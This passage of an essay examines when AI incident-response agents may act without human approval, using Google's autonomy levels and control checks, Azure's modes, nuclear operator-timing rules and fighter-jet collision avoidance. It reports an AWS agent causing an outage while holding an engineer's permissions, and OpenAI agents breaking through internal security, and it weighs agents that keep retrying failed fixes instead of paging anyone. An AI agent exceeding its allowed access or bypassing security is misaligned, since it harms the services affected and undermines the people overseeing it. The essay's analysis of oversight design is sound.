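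The outages that become public are an unusual sample. According to Increment, companies usually keep the details internal and tell customers only when necessary. GitLab instead streamed its recovery live on YouTube, to about 5,000 viewers at the peak. Google's outages were too large to hide. Amazon had already written an internal postmortem on the Cost Explorer outage when employees made the outage public by speaking to a newspaper.

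A small outage is also more newsworthy when an AI agent is involved. If an ordinary script had deleted the Cost Explorer environment, few people outside Amazon would probably have heard of it. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 did far more damage. It disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and many other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

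Companies could learn more from their own records than from any collection of published disaster reports. Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers. A company could also review the fixes its approvers refuse, by testing each one afterwards on a copy of the system. Over time, this would show how many harmful fixes and how many good ones the approvers had blocked.

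## Operating rules: when a fix may run without waiting

A company has to decide before an outage which fixes an agent may run without approval, because the people who could decide may be asleep when one happens. Google has published detailed rules for this. Older rules for nuclear power stations and fighter aircraft deal with the similar problem of what to do when a person might act too late.

### Google's five levels

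Google's scheme has five levels of autonomy, depending on which parts of the work software does. Software monitors the service at every level.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
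| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L2, an agent needs human approval before it acts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this level as either a short stage for building trust in the agent or a fallback when a safety check fails, so Google doesn't intend it to be permanent for routine repairs. AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. At L3, an agent may take only limited actions in well-defined situations. At L4, it could also keep working until the service was stable, trying a second fix if the first failed or undoing an action that did harm.

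Google's main reason for moving past L2 is workload. It expects AI to make software development up to four times faster and wants to keep the cost of operations steady. This reason would apply even if every approver answered immediately.

Each higher level requires more evidence. Reaching L1 mostly depends on having the right tools. For L2, engineers need confidence that the agent proposes correct actions and has a safe way to carry them out. For L3, the agent needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on incidents for which people have verified the right answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how high that rate must be. Showing that fewer than one fix in 100 is wrong takes about 300 correct fixes in a row, by the statistical rule that Lijo uses. An agent would need that record for each type of situation. Google may have enough incidents to establish this, but a small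 company probably doesn't.

Google collects many of the verified answers during normal work. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a record of what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. This saves a lot of tedious labelling, but a tired engineer could accept a wrong record as easily as a wrong fix, and Google would then test its agents against a wrong answer.

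### Checks before an unapproved fix runs

Google's agents send each request for a fix to a separate control program instead of running the fix directly. The program offers a limited list of tools and turns the request into an exact plan. It does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions already under way. It also scores the risk based on the time of day, current releases, other incidents and the state of the error budget.

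If an agent requests to take a group of servers out of use, for example, the program checks that the remaining servers can handle the load. It also limits how quickly such actions can happen across the company. The same rules apply to requests from people and agents.

Agents have their own identities and get permissions only when they need them. In the Cost Explorer outage at AWS, by contrast, the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it.

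These checks can stop a fix that would be dangerous under current conditions, but they can't establish whether a harmless fix addresses the real fault. An agent that blamed the wrong program could pass every check and restart that program without ending the outage.

Engineers can also use an emergency stop to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across the company.

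### When the wait comes back

If the control program detects high risk or unusual conditions, it changes an L3 request to L2 and holds it until a person approves it. The most dangerous actions, such as taking servers out of use at a region's busiest hour, therefore still have to wait.

When the risk check fails, an outage may last longer than under an ordinary approval gate. Suppose the invented shop lets its agent handle checkout faults alone and doesn't page anyone when the alarm goes off at 03:02. At 03:06 the agent asks to restore the old version, the risk check fails, and the engineer is paged. The engineer takes nine minutes to reach the proposal and three to review it, so payments return at 03:20. If the shop had always required approval and paged the engineer at the alarm, payments would have returned at 03:16.

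A company could avoid part of this delay by estimating the risk earlier. The time of day, other incidents and the remaining error budget don't depend on the agent's diagnosis, so software could check them when the alarm fires and page the engineer then if the agent will probably need approval.

Asking a person is still reasonable when the risk is high, because a fix is then more likely to be wrong or to do more damage. A busy hour alone isn't a reason to skip approval, because it makes each minute of a bad fix more harmful as well as each minute of waiting.

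It is harder to ensure that approvers can judge the requests well. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual incident skills artificially and want engineers to design safeguards instead, yet the control program sends its riskiest requests to these engineers. If agents take over routine incidents, engineers will get less practice and see mostly unusual cases.

The emergency stop could also create a queue. If an engineer withdraws L3 permission during a large outage, every agent's fix needs approval at the same time. Ten proposals that take three minutes each to review would keep one approver busy for half an hour.

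### Approval as a test of the agent

Azure's scheme is simpler. A team chooses in advance whether each incident response plan runs in review or autonomous mode, whereas Google's control program can change the level just before an action runs.

Autonomous mode doesn't always remove the wait for a person. Microsoft treats permission to change a system as a separate setting from the mode, and an autonomous agent without that permission asks a person for temporary access. A team that switches off approval could therefore still have to wait during a night-time outage until someone wakes up and grants access.

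Microsoft advises teams to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the triggers whose fixes they consistently approve. Going one trigger at a time is sensible, but four weeks is short. A fault that happens once a week would produce only four proposals in that time, and an agent that is wrong half the time could still get all four right.

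The advice also treats approval as a sign that the fix was right. If a team approved every fix without reading it, its agent would have a perfect record and gain autonomy even though nobody had checked its work. A better test would be whether each fix worked and did no harm.

### Nuclear power stations and the time to act

An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, helps designers of nuclear power stations decide whether a safety plan may rely on a person or the system must act by itself. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the standard's 1984 edition set simple timing requirements with conservative margins.

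The standard also limits the harm one mistake can do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), sent to reactor owners, quotes the rule: an operator may perform a safety action only if a single error in one manipulation would not cause the plant to exceed its design requirements. An Approve button that could delete customer data with one click would fail a similar test.

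The NRC's 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* explains how to compare the time available with the time required for actions that staff take by hand outside the control room after a fire. The time available runs from the first sign that an action is needed until harm would occur. The time required includes working out what to do, fetching tools, travelling, acting and checking the result.

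To show that an action is feasible, the station must demonstrate in a timed trial that an ordinary crew can finish it soon enough. For the action to be reliable as well, different crews must be able to repeat it under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

Actions usually take longer in a real fire than in a demonstration, because staff may meet smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve. In 2004 a panel of experts estimated how long a set of actions that took 24 minutes in a demonstration would take in a real fire. Their estimates ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. For a harder version, in which the fire had already closed three valves, the demonstrated time was 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC includes this margin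 as an illustration and doesn't require it.

Online services can use the same test. In the invented outage, payments returned 14 minutes after the alarm. If the service has had no other outages that month, the time available is its monthly downtime allowance minus the two minutes of downtime before the alarm.

| Availability target | Time available after the alarm | Enough for 14 minutes? | Enough for twice that? |
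|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 41 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| 99.95% | 20 minutes | Yes | No |
| 99.99% | 2 minutes 23 seconds | No | No |

With a 99.9% uptime target, the shop could reasonably rely on waking an engineer. At 99.95%, this would work only when things went well, and at 99.99% it wouldn't work at all.

A company can pass this kind of test on paper by using optimistic numbers. In 1996 the Salem nuclear plant changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling to another water source, allowing operators 11.3 minutes in total after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could manage this in the worst case, when a valve failed to close. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the plant's analysis had left out plausible operator mistakes. An on-call rehearsal is also too optimistic if everyone is awake and every login works.

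The basis for the official times is also disputed. In 1995 the NRC's advisers opposed using ANSI/ANS-58.8 to settle the question of manual actions because they couldn't review its technical basis, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), includes methods for calculating and validating the times. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a "30-minute design assumption", and its *Early initiation of safety systems* separately advises inspectors on operators acting sooner.

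The comparison with outages is imperfect. A reactor can suffer serious damage if an action comes too late, while an outage usually gets worse minute by minute. Nuclear plants must also keep the staff who take these actions on site at all times, so no time is lost waiting for someone to wake up and log in.

The biggest difference is the machine that replaces the person. In a 1982 estimate included in *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the NRC assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 uses, while trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later. These figures were rough and very uncertain even for nuclear plants, and they certainly don't apply to an agent that chooses its own fix. In tests by several AWS customers, the agent failed to find the right cause far more often than once in 10,000 uses.

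When a manual action would take too long, the NRC's guide suggests alternatives such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. The nearest equivalent for an online service is automatic failover to a backup. A service that can't wait for a person therefore needs some automatic protection, but that doesn't mean an AI agent should provide it.

### An aircraft that waits for its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts only when the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid hitting the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or passing out.

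Auto GCAS uses a terrain map and the aircraft's position to calculate continuously whether the aircraft can still pull up in time. Test pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Engineers therefore set the system to take over when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover. The system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and gives control back. The pilot can pull harder during the recovery or switch the system off.

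Six earlier ground-collision systems on the F-16 only gave warnings, and the accident rate didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early warnings annoying and sometimes ignored them or turned the systems off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the developers of Auto GCAS therefore put preventing unnecessary warnings ahead of recovering the aircraft. Engineers who get too many approval requests may also become annoyed and ignore them.

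The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes into the ground. The laboratory developed the system, so this estimate is not independent. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, one of the rescued pilots was an unconscious student who had less than four seconds to live.

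An approval gate could copy this rule with a timer that runs the agent's fix if nobody responds within, say, five minutes. In the invented outage, the timer would run out at 03:11, just as the engineer opened the proposal. The engineer would need a way to stop the timer to have time to read the proposal. If opening it stopped the timer, payments would return at 03:16, as before. If the engineer slept through the page, they would return at 03:13.

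A timer like this helps most on nights when nobody answers, but it may also discourage engineers from answering. Some would notice that when the fix is right, the shop is running again three minutes sooner if they stay in bed than if they get up and read it.

The aircraft rule works because the danger and the remedy are both clear. The computer can calculate when the aircraft will hit the ground, and doing nothing is almost certainly fatal, so a pull-up is nearly always better. In an outage, the agent and the engineer may both be unsure which fix is right, and waiting another five minutes usually adds only that much downtime.

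Even in aircraft, the standard manoeuvre isn't always safe. For a heavily loaded transport aircraft, turning away from a mountain may be better than climbing over it. A pull-up to avoid the ground could also cause a collision with another aircraft. A separate system chooses from nine manoeuvres to prevent mid-air collisions, and engineers had to work out how to combine it with the ground-avoidance system. Google's check for other actions under way addresses a similar problem, since two agents could each make a sensible repair that interferes with the other's.

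### Five ways to shorten the wait

A company that wants to keep human approval can make it faster or move it to a better time. The table shows several methods applied to the invented outage, assuming each works as planned.

| Method | What it shortens | Payments return |
|---|---|---|
| Page the engineer when the fix is ready | Nothing (for comparison) | 03:20 |
| Page the engineer at the alarm | Waiting for the engineer | 03:16 |
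| Also use an approver who is awake and opens the proposal in five minutes | Waiting for the engineer | 03:12 |
| Approve this kind of rollback in advance | Waiting and review | 03:08 |
| Let the agent switch off the new checkout as a first step | Waiting and review, for that step | 03:08 |
| Undo the release automatically at the alarm | Investigation, waiting and review | 03:04 |

**Paging at the alarm** saves time but wakes people for false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed. Some companies prefer to let people sleep. Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, described an agent that investigates, writes a fix and only then pages someone to approve it (*Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?*, DevOps Paradox podcast, 2026). In the invented outage, this would add four minutes of downtime. Letting people sleep is probably worth that delay when the fault is small and can wait.

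**An approver in another time zone** lets the first engineer sleep and avoids sleep inertia. This saves about four minutes, judging by incident.io's response times. But the approver may know less about the service and be quicker to trust the agent's explanation. They also need permission to approve the fix, and small companies may have nobody in a suitable time zone.

**Approving a kind of fix in advance** means that nobody has to wait for approval or review the fix during an outage. A person still makes the decision, but in the daytime, when the service isn't failing. The nuclear fire guide describes similar "preventive actions". Once staff have detected and located a fire, they follow a set list of steps to protect equipment, often without waiting for signs of damage.

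Approving too broad a category of fixes is dangerous. "The agent may undo releases" would allow a rollback during a configuration change. A safer rule might let the agent undo a release of the checkout program made in the past hour, if no configuration or database change has happened since, and only once per incident. Even then, the agent could be wrong about whether the release caused the outage, and nobody would check its diagnosis before it acted.

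**A reversible first step** can also restore service without the wait, and a person can then review the permanent repair in the morning. Google, for example, prefers to switch off only the faulty feature. Before relying on such a step, a company has to check that it is reversible. An agent can send traffic back to a server after moving it away, but it can't undo an overload that the move caused elsewhere. Restarting a program may also erase the evidence that engineers need to find the fault.

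**Fixed failover** keeps the service running while people wake up and decide what to do, but it doesn't shorten approval. Ideally it lasts the 15 to 30 minutes that *Humans aren't fast enough for 4 9's* recommends. In the invented outage, the engineer approved the fix 12 minutes after the alarm, so 15 minutes would have been enough. Thirty would also have let most of the engineer's grogginess pass before they decided.

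This protection is expensive, and it has to work the first time anyone needs it. incident.io keeps a second copy of its system running in another region and practises switching to it within the monthly downtime that 99.99% availability allows. It also tests the system automatically and pages its engineers if a test fails.

Switching to a backup doesn't help if the backup has the same fault. If the shop had already put the faulty checkout program on its backup servers, only undoing the release would help. Switching can also lose data if the backup database is behind the main one. Fixed rules work best for faults that engineers have anticipated, so agents are most useful for unexpected ones.

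### Should agents answer the page first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to alarms before people do. He says companies designed alarms, instructions and on-call shifts around the shortage of human attention, but agents can examine every alarm, and many weaker signals that nobody would wake a person for. Agents would fix what they could and page an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

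Under his proposal, engineers would sleep through false alarms and routine faults, and would be more alert for the serious ones. It also keeps more human approval than the title suggests. Some fixes would run automatically, but for others the agent would write a code change and explain why it was safe, and the engineer would approve or reject it.

That could leave the engineer approving changes they can't judge. OneUptime's 22 engineers ship about half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, according to DevOps Paradox. Dhandala would put an agent on call today but still wants a person to approve changes to the live service. Someone who hasn't read the surrounding code is unlikely to spot a bad change at three in the morning. Darin Pope, one of the hosts, gave the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent may make the program ignore the missing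 value without finding out why it was missing, a change that would stop the crash and look reasonable.

Tane suggests a trial that any team can start immediately. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access investigates the team's noisiest alarm, and the team counts how often its engineers conclude something the agent didn't. The trial is safe and takes little effort, but it's easy to pass. Most noisy alarms are false, so an agent that called every alarm harmless would do well. The trial also doesn't test fixes, because the agent doesn't make any.

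Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about the ones they can't fix. An agent has to be complex to handle a wide range of faults, and that complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict. He cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly.

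Hochstein also cites a recent case in which OpenAI's agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He notes that they pursued their goals in ways people would consider unreasonable, including breaking through internal security. The case makes it harder to assume that an agent will stop where a sensible colleague would, but it doesn't show how often an operations agent would do something similar, because those agents weren't repairing a service.

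Hochstein predicts an outage in which agents try to repair a difficult fault and make it worse. People join only after several failed attempts, and then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, perhaps while the agents keep making changes. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and the published accounts of the Cost Explorer outage don't describe engineers struggling against an agent.

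Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will ask for help when it can't solve a problem. Tane expects it to page someone, while Hochstein worries that it will keep trying. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to page anyone, so a company shouldn't let the agent alone decide when to do so.

Requiring approval for every fix would prevent Hochstein's scenario from starting without a person present, but limiting failed attempts would reduce the danger with less disruption. In the invented shop, each attempt takes nine minutes: four to investigate, two to carry out the fix and three to check it. If the agent fails three times before paging anyone, the page goes out at 03:29 and the engineer starts work at 03:38. If a fixed rule requires a page after the first failure and blocks further unapproved fixes, the engineer starts at 03:20 and has only one failed repair to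 understand. The engineer would still sleep through every incident that the agent fixed on the first attempt.
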